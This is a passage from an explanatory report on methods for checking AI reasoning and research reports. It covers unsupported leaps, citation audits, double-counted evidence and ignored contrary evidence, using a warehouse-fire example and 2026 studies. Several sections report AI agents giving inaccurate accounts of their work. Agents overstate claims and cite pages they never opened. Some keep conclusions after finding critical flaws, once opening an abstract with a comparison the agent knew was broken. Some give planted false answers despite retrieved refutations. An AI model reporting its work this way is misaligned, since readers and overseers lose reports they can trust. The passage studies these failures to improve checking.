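Weakening each step to "probably" creates a new problem, because the uncertainty accumulates over several steps. With the invented numbers used earlier, the neighbour's report left a 50% chance that the van was there. Suppose the owner is with the van 80% of the time when it is out at night, and the report contains no evidence about who was driving. The chance that the owner was there with the van is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Believing a neighbour and assuming that people drive their own vans both sound reasonable,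 but a checker that approved both steps would have approved a conclusion that is more likely false than true. VeryTrace could make this mistake, because its last check has a language model treat all the earlier claims as valid. A checker can avoid it only by carrying the uncertainty forward from step to step, as a Bayesian network does.

### Could a missing fact change the answer?

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) uses a test that needs neither a list of premises nor the right answer. The model is given a table of five candidates and must determine whether exactly one qualifies. One entry reads NOT_SUPPLIED, which the instructions define as "unknown", not "false". The model may look up the missing value once before it answers.

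If the model names a candidate without checking a missing value, a program tries each possible value and works out the correct answer for each. If the correct answer changes, the model's claim was unsupported, whatever the missing value really is.

Qwen3-32B, an open model, made an unsupported claim in 33 of 512 responses. In one case its reasoning included the point that the missing value could matter, then treated it as a "no". Gemma 4, from Google, looked up the value all 512 times. These results show that one model can have this fault when another doesn't, but they cover only two models on two artificial tasks, so they don't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

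In a separate set of 64 cases, Qwen made 21 unsupported claims, 11 of which were correct by luck. Checking the answers against a key would have missed those 11.

Bronder also tried to repair the 33 claims by returning to the point where the model had answered. When the model received a value that ruled out its candidate, it withdrew all 33 claims. When it received a reply of the same form and length that contained no information, it withdrew none, so another turn without new evidence did not help in this setup.

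The same test works on the step from the van to its owner. The missing fact is who was driving. If it was the owner, the report is right about who was there, but if it was an employee or a thief, the report may well be wrong. The report's flat statement that the owner was there is therefore unsupported, and a reader can see that without knowing who was driving.

Applying the test to a whole case is harder. Bronder's tables have one gap and a short list of values that could fill it, but a real investigation has too many gaps to list, and with enough imagination almost any of them could change the conclusion. For example, there might have been a second, identical van. Someone has to decide which possibilities deserve attention, and the test doesn't help with that.

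### Do the cited sources support the claims?

A leap can also occur at the bottom of the chart, between a source and the sentence that cites it. These leaps are the easiest to look for in bulk because the citation identifies the premise.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited research reports by 14 models. A program matched each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Among the open models, the lowest share of supported claims was 24%.

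When the researchers raised the number of searches and other tool calls that two models could make from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who clicked on a few of them would have seen no sign that fewer claims were supported.

Some of these failures may come from the method. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program assigns it to every uncited sentence before it, including any that are the model's own inferences. The judge also failed claims it was unsure about. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which is some protection but not much for an audit of this size.

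*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) ran a similar audit on three open models that answered unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations were to papers or trials that don't exist. Of the 4,649 real ones that Jeong could assess, 15.9% didn't support the claim, according to a judge that read the title and abstract. With a judge from a different developer, the figure was 10.6%.

These rates look far better than those of Onweller and colleagues, but much of the difference may lie in the counting. Jeong's main judge could also answer that a paper supported a claim in part, and it did so for 46.7% of the citations. It found full support for only 37.4%. The middle group is where one would expect to find leaps, since a source that supports part of a claim often supports a weaker version of it. (Some of these claims may have full support in the body of the paper, which the judge didn't read.)

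A citation can be wrong without the claim being a leap. One model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and cited a paper on eye disease. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial but gave the wrong reference number. As with the people who forgot to cite a premise, the support existed but wasn't cited correctly. A reader can't follow such a citation to the evidence, but correcting the reference fixes it, whereas the remedy for a leap is to weaken or withdraw the claim.

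It is also unclear how far the judges, two language models, can be trusted. Jeong measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges' agreement with each other was 0.755. In a preliminary check by people who weren't medical experts, agreement with the judges was only 0.29 and 0.51. The people found fewer bad citations than the judges did, and medical experts might agree with either group.

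Even a perfect citation audit would check only the lowest row of the warehouse chart. All four of the report's citations would pass, even though its conclusion that the owner burned the building down is an unsupported leap.

### Would a strict checker flag everything?

Ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated, as the half-past-one example showed, so a checker that requires every premise to be stated will reject nearly everything people write about evidence. When VERICOT wasn't allowed to add premises, for example, at least 96% of the chains failed on each set of questions.

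Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) measured the false alarms directly in *When the Chain Breaks*. Their tool, ReasonDiag, links steps to premises and tests them with Z3. They chose to count any small leap or unstated assumption as an error. ReasonDiag also flags a factual claim if a web search finds conflicting evidence or no evidence. On 1,171 hand-labelled, checkable sentences from 13 chains of thought, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its alarms were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its alarms were correct.

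Chen and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a missed error is worse than a false alarm, because finding a missed error means searching the whole text, while checking a false alarm means rereading one sentence. That argument is fair for one person studying one important piece of reasoning, but much weaker for someone with hundreds of reports to read, who will soon stop checking the alarms if seven in ten are false.

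A better approach is to let the checker add the missing premise and then check whether that premise is acceptable. VERICOT includes a similar step, in which a language model judges each added premise. The model rated between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the questions, and roughly a fifth of them unnecessary.

This should separate real leaps from harmless gaps better than a strict logical test does, but the evidence so far is thin.

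The judge was a language model, so people might not agree with its verdicts. The share of correct answers was also slightly lower on all three sets of questions when the feedback included those verdicts.

Whether a premise is acceptable also depends on the case, so a judge given only the premise can't assess it properly. The judge needs the facts that might make this case an exception, and some idea of how much the conclusion depends on the premise.

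A checker that had both could list the added premises for the reader, starting with the most doubtful and important, instead of giving a pass or a fail. For the warehouse report, that list would begin with the assumption that an owner who is present at a fire and stands to gain from it usually started it. The assumption that investigators usually identify residue correctly could go near the bottom.

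## Can the methods detect evidence counted twice?

A checker that tests each step against its own premises can approve every step in an argument that counts evidence twice. In the warehouse report, the neighbour's sighting (E1) and the newspaper story (E2) are each, on their own, a reason to think the van was there. The error occurs only when someone counts them as two separate pieces of evidence, so a checker has to look at how the items of evidence are related.

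With the invented numbers used earlier, the van's prior odds are 1 to 4 and the neighbour's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the probability that the van was there is 50%. Someone who mistakes the newspaper for a second, equally reliable witness multiplies the odds by 4 again. The odds become 4 to 1, or 80%, and the probability that the owner set the fire rises from 29% to 45%, although nobody has learned anything new about the van.

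### Copies, shared sources and shared causes of error

How much a second piece of evidence adds depends on whether it could be right when the first is wrong. A newspaper that only repeats the neighbour's account is wrong whenever the neighbour is, so it adds no evidence about the van.

Two analysts who independently study the same blurred photograph can make up for each other's misreadings, but not for errors in the photograph itself.

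Findings can also come from separate sources and still share a cause of error. Suppose a second neighbour, who has never spoken to the first, reports the van too. There is a 25% chance that the street lamp was out, in which case both neighbours were guessing, and each would report the van half the time whether or not it was there. With the lamp on, each would report it with probability 0.9 if it was there and 0.1 if it wasn't. Each neighbour's overall figures are still 0.8 and 0.2, so each report alone still has a ratio of 4. For the two together:

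- P(both report the van | it was there) = 0.75 × 0.9² + 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.67
- P(both report the van | it was not) = 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.07

| Second item | Combined likelihood ratio for the van | Probability that the van was there |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper that copies the neighbour | 4 | 50% |
| A second neighbour who relied on the same lamp | 9.6 | 71% |
| A second neighbour whose errors are unrelated | 16 | 80% |

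Treating the second neighbour as a copy would also be a mistake, because it would throw away real evidence.

Schum's formula for the Sacco and Vanzetti witnesses follows the same principle, because Wade's statement added less if Pelser was more reliable. On this account, a second witness's corroboration is useful because the first might be mistaken, and it becomes redundant as that possibility shrinks.

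Two items can also be independent for one conclusion and partly redundant for another. If the neighbours' errors are unrelated, it is correct to multiply their ratios for the van's presence. Each report also has a ratio of 2.85 for the owner's guilt, but multiplying those gives 8.1 and a 54% probability of guilt, which is too high. Both neighbours can tell us only that the van was there, so the calculation has to go through the van:

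(0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.2²) / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²) = 5.8

That gives 45%. It is the right answer for two independent witnesses and the wrong one for a witness and a copy.

### Drawing the network correctly

A Bayesian network prevents the mistake if its arrows show where the newspaper got its story:

```
   Counts the sighting twice           Counts it once

   V: the van was there                V: the van was there
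       |            |                           |
       v            v                           v
   N: neighbour  P: newspaper          N: neighbour reports it
   reports it    reports it                     |

v

P: newspaper repeats it
```

In the network on the right, the probability of the story depends only on the neighbour's report, so the story has a likelihood ratio of 1 once we know that report. The two neighbours' reports would instead share a variable for the street lamp.

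Software will calculate an answer from either network, so a formal model can itself double count. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk in their own model, which uses 206 indicators to estimate how likely it is that an AI system or an animal is conscious. The model assumes that indicators of the same underlying trait are independent once one knows whether the system has that trait. They call this assumption unrealistic, because many indicators reflect abilities with a common cause, and warn that it may make the evidence look stronger than it is. They kept it because dropping it would make the calculation harder and require them to specify many more relationships.

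They illustrate the problem with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. They add that two newspapers relying on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one paper, but not as good as two independent stories.

Shiller and colleagues think the structure of their model partly limits the damage from double counting, because related indicators affect the result only through a shared intermediate variable. The warehouse network has the same protection. An analyst who counted a hundred copies of the neighbour's statement as separate evidence would become almost certain, and far too confident, that the van was there, but the probability of guilt could not rise above 56%, its value when the van's presence is certain.

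### What is a partly dependent report worth?

For estimates of a quantity, such as a company's revenue, there is a simple formula for partial dependence. Suppose *k* reports have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Together they are worth this many independent reports:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

| Correlation (ρ) | Worth of 5 reports | Worth of 100 reports |
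|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 9.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any number of reports is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives the formula from a model in which several readers extract a figure from one document. The document's own error has variance σ², and each reader adds a separate error with variance ν². The average of *k* readings then has an error variance of σ² + ν²/*k*, so adding readers reduces only the second term. The correlation between two readings, ρ, is σ²/(σ² + ν²), and dividing the variance of one reading by the variance of the average gives the formula. It is exact only if the errors are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated.

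Bara tested the effect of ignoring dependence between readings by having a small language model estimate fictional companies' revenue from memos. One method of combining the estimates treated every reading as independent and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% with 32 readings of the same memo. With 16 readings from 16 separate memos, the figure was 93%, so the drop came from sharing a memo rather than from the number of readings.

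One method allowed for the shared memo but assumed that the model's misreadings of it were independent, and its ranges were still right as little as 85% of the time. The misreadings had a correlation of about 0.72, and a method that used this estimate gave ranges that were right 94% to 95% of the time. Running the same model again on the same document therefore adds little evidence, because the model tends to make the same mistake.

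### Can a checker tell from the wording?

Bara also proves that no rule can always distinguish copied reports from independent ones using the reports alone. Suppose two reports, each right 70% of the time, both say yes, and the prior odds are even. If one report is a copy of the other, the probability that the answer is yes is 70%. If they are independent, it is 84.5%. The reports can be identical in both situations, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both, and it will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

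Filters that look for similar wording can badly miscount sources. Bara tried one on sets of four reports about the same company. Replacing the explanations in the reports with differently worded ones raised the filter's source count by 1.4 on average. Replacing one true source with four raised the count by only 0.04. Bara designed the wording to be difficult, so this doesn't show how often filters fail in ordinary use.

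A checker with many claims from the same two sources can do better, because shared mistakes suggest that the sources aren't independent. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes a method that estimates how likely it is that one source copied the other, based on how often the two agree on true values, agree on false values, and differ. For a given number of agreements, copying is more probable when more of the shared values are false. Two careful newspapers should agree about most facts, but if both misspell the warehouse owner's name in the same way, one may have copied the other or both may have used the same source. The method needs some idea of which values are false, and it has almost nothing to compare if the sources share only a single sentence about a van.

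### Do language models notice repeated evidence?

Models can recognise that two items share a source and still count them as independent. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with clinical trials, which often produce several papers each. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to assess the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and it already had the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. When asked which of two further papers was independent, it chose the one from a different trial in all 10 runs. When asked in separate calls to weigh the evidence, it marked another STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all 5 runs.

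The same happened with two other medical claims. GPT-5.5 handled exact repeats correctly, so it missed the shared source only when the second paper was different. Telling it to group papers by trial reduced the error from 4 calls in 5 to none on each of two further claims, and the model still gave credit to the independent trials. Two small open models made the error every time, even with the instruction. These results cover few medical claims, and repeating a call shows only how consistent a model is on that claim.

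In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found more encouraging results in invented scenarios with conflicting reports. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, mostly discounted repeated evidence. Its choices shifted by 2 percentage points when a report was repeated and by 5.7 when a second speaker passed on the same evidence, compared with 58.7 when the second speaker had separate evidence. But a model that distinguishes repeated from separate evidence in one arrangement may not do so in another. Whether evidence was shared or separate changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points in one part of the test and 0.7 in another.

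The way software divides evidence into records can also change how much weight a model gives it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words from one document, either as a single record or split into four. Splitting the text raised the probability share of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered that share by 9 to 32 points. A search tool that cuts a long article into several results could therefore make a model overcount it, even if no text has been copied.

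### Why counting each source once can make a model worse

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested the obvious remedy of telling the model to count each source only once. Each of their 2,976 cases has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that give three reports each. Each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers set the correlation between the errors of a source's reports at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, with 744 cases at each level. At 0 the reports err independently despite sharing a source label, and at 1 they always agree. The prompt stated these numbers and the prior probability, so the researchers could calculate the exact answer to every case.

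They tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with little or no extended reasoning. Each model answered every case from a plain list of reports, and again with an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. Mismatch is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one, so lower is better.

Suppose the prior odds are even, all six reports are "yes", and their errors are independent. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so six raise the probability to 98%. A model that uses only one report from each source reaches only 78%, because it ignores the other four. If each source's reports were copies of one another, 78% would be correct.

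Opus and Sol didn't need the instruction. With the plain list, all but three of their 5,952 answers were within 0.001 of the correct probability. When told to count each source once, they followed the rule in every case, and their mismatch at zero correlation rose by 0.044 because the rule was wrong there.

Haiku made a different mistake by giving too much weight to a source whose three reports agreed. In the table, a weight of 1 equals one independent report.

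| Correlation | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight, plain list | Effect of the instruction on Opus and Sol | Effect on Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.044 worse | 0.030 worse |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.6 | 0.023 worse | 0.007 worse |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 | 0.012 worse | 0.010 better |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 | No change | 0.030 better |

Haiku usually followed the instruction, so its errors became roughly those of the rule. At low correlations the rule was worse than Haiku's own judgement, and at high correlations it was better. (The formula for partial dependence would give weights of 1.88 and 1.36 in the middle rows, which is close but not exact for yes-or-no reports.)

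Luna's answers stayed too close to the prior. At zero correlation, its mismatch with the plain list was 0.079, so even following a rule with a mismatch of 0.044 would have been an improvement. Luna rarely followed the rule. Only 165 of its 744 answers matched the rule's, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the prior. But the instruction still moved Luna's answers in the right direction on average, reducing its mismatch by 0.014. At the other three correlation levels, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

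Checking whether a model follows the instruction doesn't show whether the instruction helps. At zero correlation, the instruction did the most harm to the models that followed it most closely and helped the one that followed it least. Testing whether it helps requires comparing each model's answers with and without it, on cases with known answers.

Shao and colleagues also tried telling the model, in a gentler note, that copies add nothing and that what other reports from the same source add depends on how they were produced. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it reduced Haiku's mismatch on fully dependent reports by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict rule. According to Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models where documents came from can also weaken the effect of documents that aren't copies.

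Krishna and colleagues' grouping instruction looks more successful partly because they measured something easier. They recorded whether the model called a second paper independent, not how much weight the model gave it. A later analysis of the same trial may deserve some weight, and their test can't show whether the model gave it the right amount after grouping.

The main limit of Shao and colleagues' experiment is that the prompt stated the reliability and the correlation, which a real file almost never does. In a follow-up, they withheld the correlation and described the dependence in words. Opus then came within 0.001 of the fully informed answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, down from all 998. Nobody could reliably match that answer without the missing numbers, so the drop isn't simply due to bad reasoning. Still, it means we can infer little from the near-perfect scores with the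 plain list about how these models would handle evidence from a neighbour and a newspaper.

### When a model and its source make the same mistakes

Two AI systems can err for the same reason even if they read different documents. Shao and colleagues cite 2025 research by Kim and colleagues, who found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different developers.

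Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models respond to answers they were already likely to give. In more than ten million trials, they gave twelve models proposed answers from tools and other sources. The models accepted wrong answers more readily when the mistakes were typical of their own. For example, if a faulty calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 instead of 127, a model already inclined to answer 137 may treat the result as confirmation.

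In Kawada and Kellis's theory, a model that follows Bayes' rule gives its earlier opinion a weight of exactly 1, and a higher weight would count that opinion again. Every weight they measured was below 1, and in arithmetic the weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. The models therefore gave their own opinions too little weight rather than counting them twice, even though they were easier to persuade of an error they were prone to make.

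As in Shao and colleagues' experiment, the effect depended on how good the model already was, and the same evidence could improve a weak model and harm a strong one. On some logic problems, even models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it went on to adopt it 93% to 100% of the time.

When a model checks a report written by the same model, its agreement is some evidence that the report is correct, but weaker evidence than agreement from a checker that makes different mistakes.

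### What does a checker need?

A checker first needs to know where each item of evidence came from and what it passed through on the way. A registration number often links papers about the same clinical trial. When several AI agents contribute to a report, the system can record which documents each one read. According to Shao and colleagues, *Consensus Is Not Evidence*, an anonymous paper from 2026, proposes discounting agents' agreement based on how much their documents overlap.

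Bara points out that such records can show that two items share a source, but they can't rule out a shared cause of error, because they may omit one, such as the broken lamp. People can also hide their sources to make their reports look independent.

The checker also needs an estimate of how strongly the items depend on one another. Bara could estimate the correlation from 100 practice cases with known answers, but there is no such set for one street on one night. The practical course is to work out the result twice, once as if the second item were a pure copy and once as if it were independent. If the conclusion is the same both times, the exact correlation doesn't matter. (This assumes that the items' errors don't tend to cancel out, which would make them worth more than independent ones.)

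For a reader who doesn't know where the newspaper got its story, the probability that the van was there is between 50% and 80%, so the newspaper's source is worth finding out. The probability that the owner set the fire is between 29% and 45%. Even if the newspaper had its own witness, the evidence about the van would leave the owner more likely innocent than guilty.

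## Can the methods detect contrary evidence that was ignored?

With the invented numbers used so far, the neighbour's report gives a 50% chance that the van was at the warehouse and a 29% chance that the owner set the fire. The toll record, which the AI left out of its report, changes both figures a lot. Suppose that if the van was at the warehouse at 23:00, there is a 5% chance of a record placing it 80 km away at 22:50, because that would take a faulty clock or a copied number plate. Suppose the chance is 50% if the van was elsewhere, since it may not have passed a toll. The likelihood ratio for the van's presence is then 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which changes even odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

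For the owner's guilt, the calculation again has to go through the van:

- P(neighbour's report and toll record | owner set the fire) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.046
- P(neighbour's report and toll record | owner did not) = 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.094

The ratio is 0.49, and the probability of guilt falls from 29% to 6.5%, which is lower than the 12.5% it was before anyone had heard from the neighbour. The two items together are therefore evidence for the owner's innocence, but the AI's report used only the one that points to guilt.

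Ignoring contrary evidence breaks what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the requirement of total evidence, the rule that someone judging how probable a conclusion is should use all the relevant evidence they have. The rule matters because evidence gives only defeasible support, which one more fact can reverse. But it covers only evidence that someone already has, so an investigator who never asked for the toll records would not break it.

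Contrary evidence can be missing from a report for different reasons, and a checker needs different material to detect each:

| What went wrong | In the warehouse case | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| A cited source contains the evidence, but the report leaves it out. | The investigators' statement about residue also mentions solvents. | The full text of the cited sources |
| The agent retrieved the evidence and did not act on it. | The toll record came back from a search, and the agent carried on. | A log of what the agent retrieved |
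| The agent never looked for the evidence. | The agent never asked for toll records. | A search of its own, or a list of what was available |

The finished report can be word for word the same in all of these cases and in the case where the agent searched properly and there was no toll record to find. A chart drawn from the report would then be the same too, so no method of reading the chart can distinguish an honest report from a selective one.

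Reports would be easier to check if they listed unsuccessful searches, because finding nothing can be evidence. Suppose the agent had asked for toll records and found none for the van. The probability of finding none is 0.95 if the van was at the warehouse and 0.5 if it wasn't, so this result would raise the probability that it was there from 50% to 66%.

### Contrary evidence inside the cited sources

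A report can cite a paper for one of its findings and leave out another that points the other way. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this kind of overstatement "smoothing". A claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from a body of evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. Their program, SmoothScore, uses language models to look for such claims in five steps:

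1. Extract the report's main conclusions, keeping any qualifications.
2. Send two agents through every document the report cites. One collects passages that support the conclusion, and the other, the skeptic, collects passages that limit or contradict it.
3. List the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss.
4. File each passage under the aspect it concerns, whichever side it is on.
5. Have a judge score the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

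Sorting by aspect lets the judge compare evidence about the same thing. One report concluded that building images from tokens, as language models build text, looked more promising than the approach used in Stable Diffusion. The first agent found that Emu3, a token-based model, had beaten a version of Stable Diffusion in human ratings. The skeptic found a table in the same paper in which Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test. An audit that checked only whether the paper supports the claim could easily have passed it.

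The researchers scored seven systems on four sets of questions. These are the results for the largest set, where each system wrote about 65 reports:

| System | Conclusions scored 3 or more | Conclusions scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 4% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61% | 7% |
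| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Singha Roy and colleagues regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. To test the judge, two annotators scored 73 of the claims with the same instructions. They gave the same score 58% of the time, and the judge matched the first annotator 56% of the time, so by that measure the judge did about as well as a person. But the first annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Applying that rate to Sonnet 5's figure would lower it from 60% to about 37%, before adding any smoothed claims the judge missed. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the percentages, since the same judge scored them all.

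The agents often had not read the passages they left out. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Each model opened none of the pages it cited in about two-thirds of its reports. Luna worked mostly from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters and were rarely long enough to include a study's limitations.

The researchers then gave the two models the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both, and had them rewrite their reports. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

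| What the model had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Telling a model to be careful or giving it the full text does little on its own, because the model has to both read the evidence and try to qualify its claims. The revised reports often kept their main conclusion. For example, one report advised that an AI system learning new tasks should protect its old knowledge softly and never freeze it permanently, although some of the evidence favoured freezing. The revised version still recommended protecting old knowledge but listed both methods.

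SmoothScore would probably miss both omissions in the warehouse report, because its skeptic reads only what the report cites. It could find the solvents if the investigators' statement mentioned them, but the toll record is in a part of the file that the report never cites.

### Contrary evidence that the agent had already retrieved

To tell whether an agent ignored something it retrieved, a checker has to compare the agent's report with its search log. *DRNoise* (2026) does this for questions with known answers. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from certificates, schedules and arrival records, and two separate chains of records lead to it. The testers ran each agent on these records, then added one ordinary-looking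 document that stated a wrong answer, such as a short trade review naming another supplier, and ran the agent again.

| Model | Correct answers without the misleading document | Correct answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |

These four models lost between 66 and 88 percentage points. (A fifth, Qwen3-32B, could solve only 13% of the tasks to begin with.)

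GPT-5.4's logs show that it retrieved at least one true record in all 100 runs with the misleading document. But it made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete chain of records in only 16 runs, down from 45. It gave the planted answer on 68 tasks it had previously answered correctly, and it had a complete chain in only 10 of them. Stopping too early therefore seems to explain much of the drop.

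The testers read three selected logs closely. In two of them, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it. In the supplier task, the retrieved records were also enough to identify the right supplier. Three selected logs can't show how common this is.

A formula in *DRNoise* separates finding a refutation from using it:

P(false answer) = (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁

Here r is the probability that the agent retrieves a refutation before it stops, δ₀ is the probability that it gives the false answer if it doesn't retrieve one, and δ₁ is the probability that it gives the false answer if it does. Longer searches raise r but don't necessarily lower δ₁. Early stopping alone can still cause many false answers. Suppose a refutation takes three lookups, the agent has a 30% chance of stopping before each, and it accepts the false answer whenever it stops early. It completes all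 three lookups only 0.7³ = 34% of the time, so it gives the false answer in 66% of cases even if it reasons perfectly about what it finds.

GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when given all the records directly, answering 91 of the 100 tasks correctly despite the misleading document. A general instruction to verify evidence helped much less, raising the number of correct answers from 12 to 28 in a single set of runs. More specific instructions raised it to 67, but the testers wrote them knowing that the misleading document was a false summary.

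Full research reports have the same weakness. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added one misleading document to the sources available to several research agents. The share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7%. Yet five language models with search tools had each classified all of these documents as misleading when checking them one at a time, and three of those models were also used in the open-source agents in the experiment. Checking each important source separately can therefore catch problems that the same model misses while writing a report.

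Contrary evidence can also come from an agent's own experiments. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) examined 800 research runs by eight combinations of models and software. An AI judge with access to the code, data and logs found that the agents left contradictory evidence unaddressed in 60.8% of the runs. In 82.5%, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. In one run, the agent noted that its baseline was broken but didn't make the one-line fix, and opened its abstract with the faulty comparison.

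The judge's labels agreed well with those of human experts on 50 runs (Cohen's kappa 0.75), although Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the category that includes the 82.5% figure. They suggest that software could hold back a report until the agent changes either the faulty result or the claim. Similarly, for evidence from searches, a checker could list every retrieved item that counts against a conclusion and reject the report until the agent mentions each one or gives a reason for setting it aside. An analyst with the warehouse file would catch the missing toll record this way, provided the checker recognises that a line of toll data bears on a claim about a van.

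### Evidence that nobody looked for

A search log doesn't include evidence the agent never retrieved. Xiao and colleagues found that the order of documents changes what an agent reads. They treat the documents it reads as a biased sample from a known pool. Each document has a score from −1, for evidence against a claim, to 1, for evidence in favour. They aim to estimate the pool's average score from the few documents the agent opened.

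Before the search, a model predicts the score of every document in the pool. The estimate starts from the average of those predictions, m̄, and corrects it using the documents that the agent read:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

N is the number of documents in the pool and K is the maximum number of search rounds. For the document that the agent read in round t, Yₜ is the actual score, mₜ is the predicted score and pₜ is the probability that the agent would choose that document. sₜ is the probability that the search would last until that round. Dividing by these probabilities gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to reach.

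Suppose a pool holds five documents that score 1 and five that score −1, so the true average is 0. The model predicts 0 for all ten, and the agent reads only one. It has a 16% chance of choosing each supporting document and a 4% chance of choosing each opposing one. The raw score of the document it reads would average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. After the correction, a supporting document counts as 1/(10 × 0.16) = 0.625 and an opposing one as −1/(10 × 0.04) = −2.5. The average is then 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which matches the true average.

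Each estimate in this example is still wrong, and −2.5 is outside the scale, which runs from −1 to 1. Xiao and colleagues therefore move each estimate part of the way back towards m̄ and limit it to that range. The estimates then vary less, but they are no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that few real searches meet. Somebody must fix the pool beforehand, the software must record the true probabilities, and the agent must have some chance of reading every document and of reaching every round. If the agent has no chance of reading some documents, the method gives only a range for the average. For example, if the agent cannot read 20% of the pool and the rest averages 0.5, the overall average lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

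On questions from medical reviews, the full method had an average error of 0.158, compared with 0.174 for averaging the documents the agent had read. With a publicly available research agent and a different set of questions, the full method reduced the error from 0.573 to 0.229. Nearly all of that improvement came from predicting the unread documents, since averaging the predictions without reading anything gave an error of 0.240. On the medical questions, predictions alone did worse than reading, with an error of 0.257.

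The warehouse file is a fixed pool of six known items, so this method could show that the AI's four were one-sided. It would not show how much the toll record matters, because a simple average weights every document equally. The method allows other weights, but somebody has to choose them in advance. A search of the open web has no such fixed pool.

A simpler way to test whether the search affected the result is to rerun it. The checker can put opposing documents first, or have the agent start from the rival conclusion, and see whether the agent's answer changes. Xiao and colleagues prove that their correction can't replace reruns for this purpose, because two searches of the same pool should give the same corrected average even if they led the agent to read very different documents.

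### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

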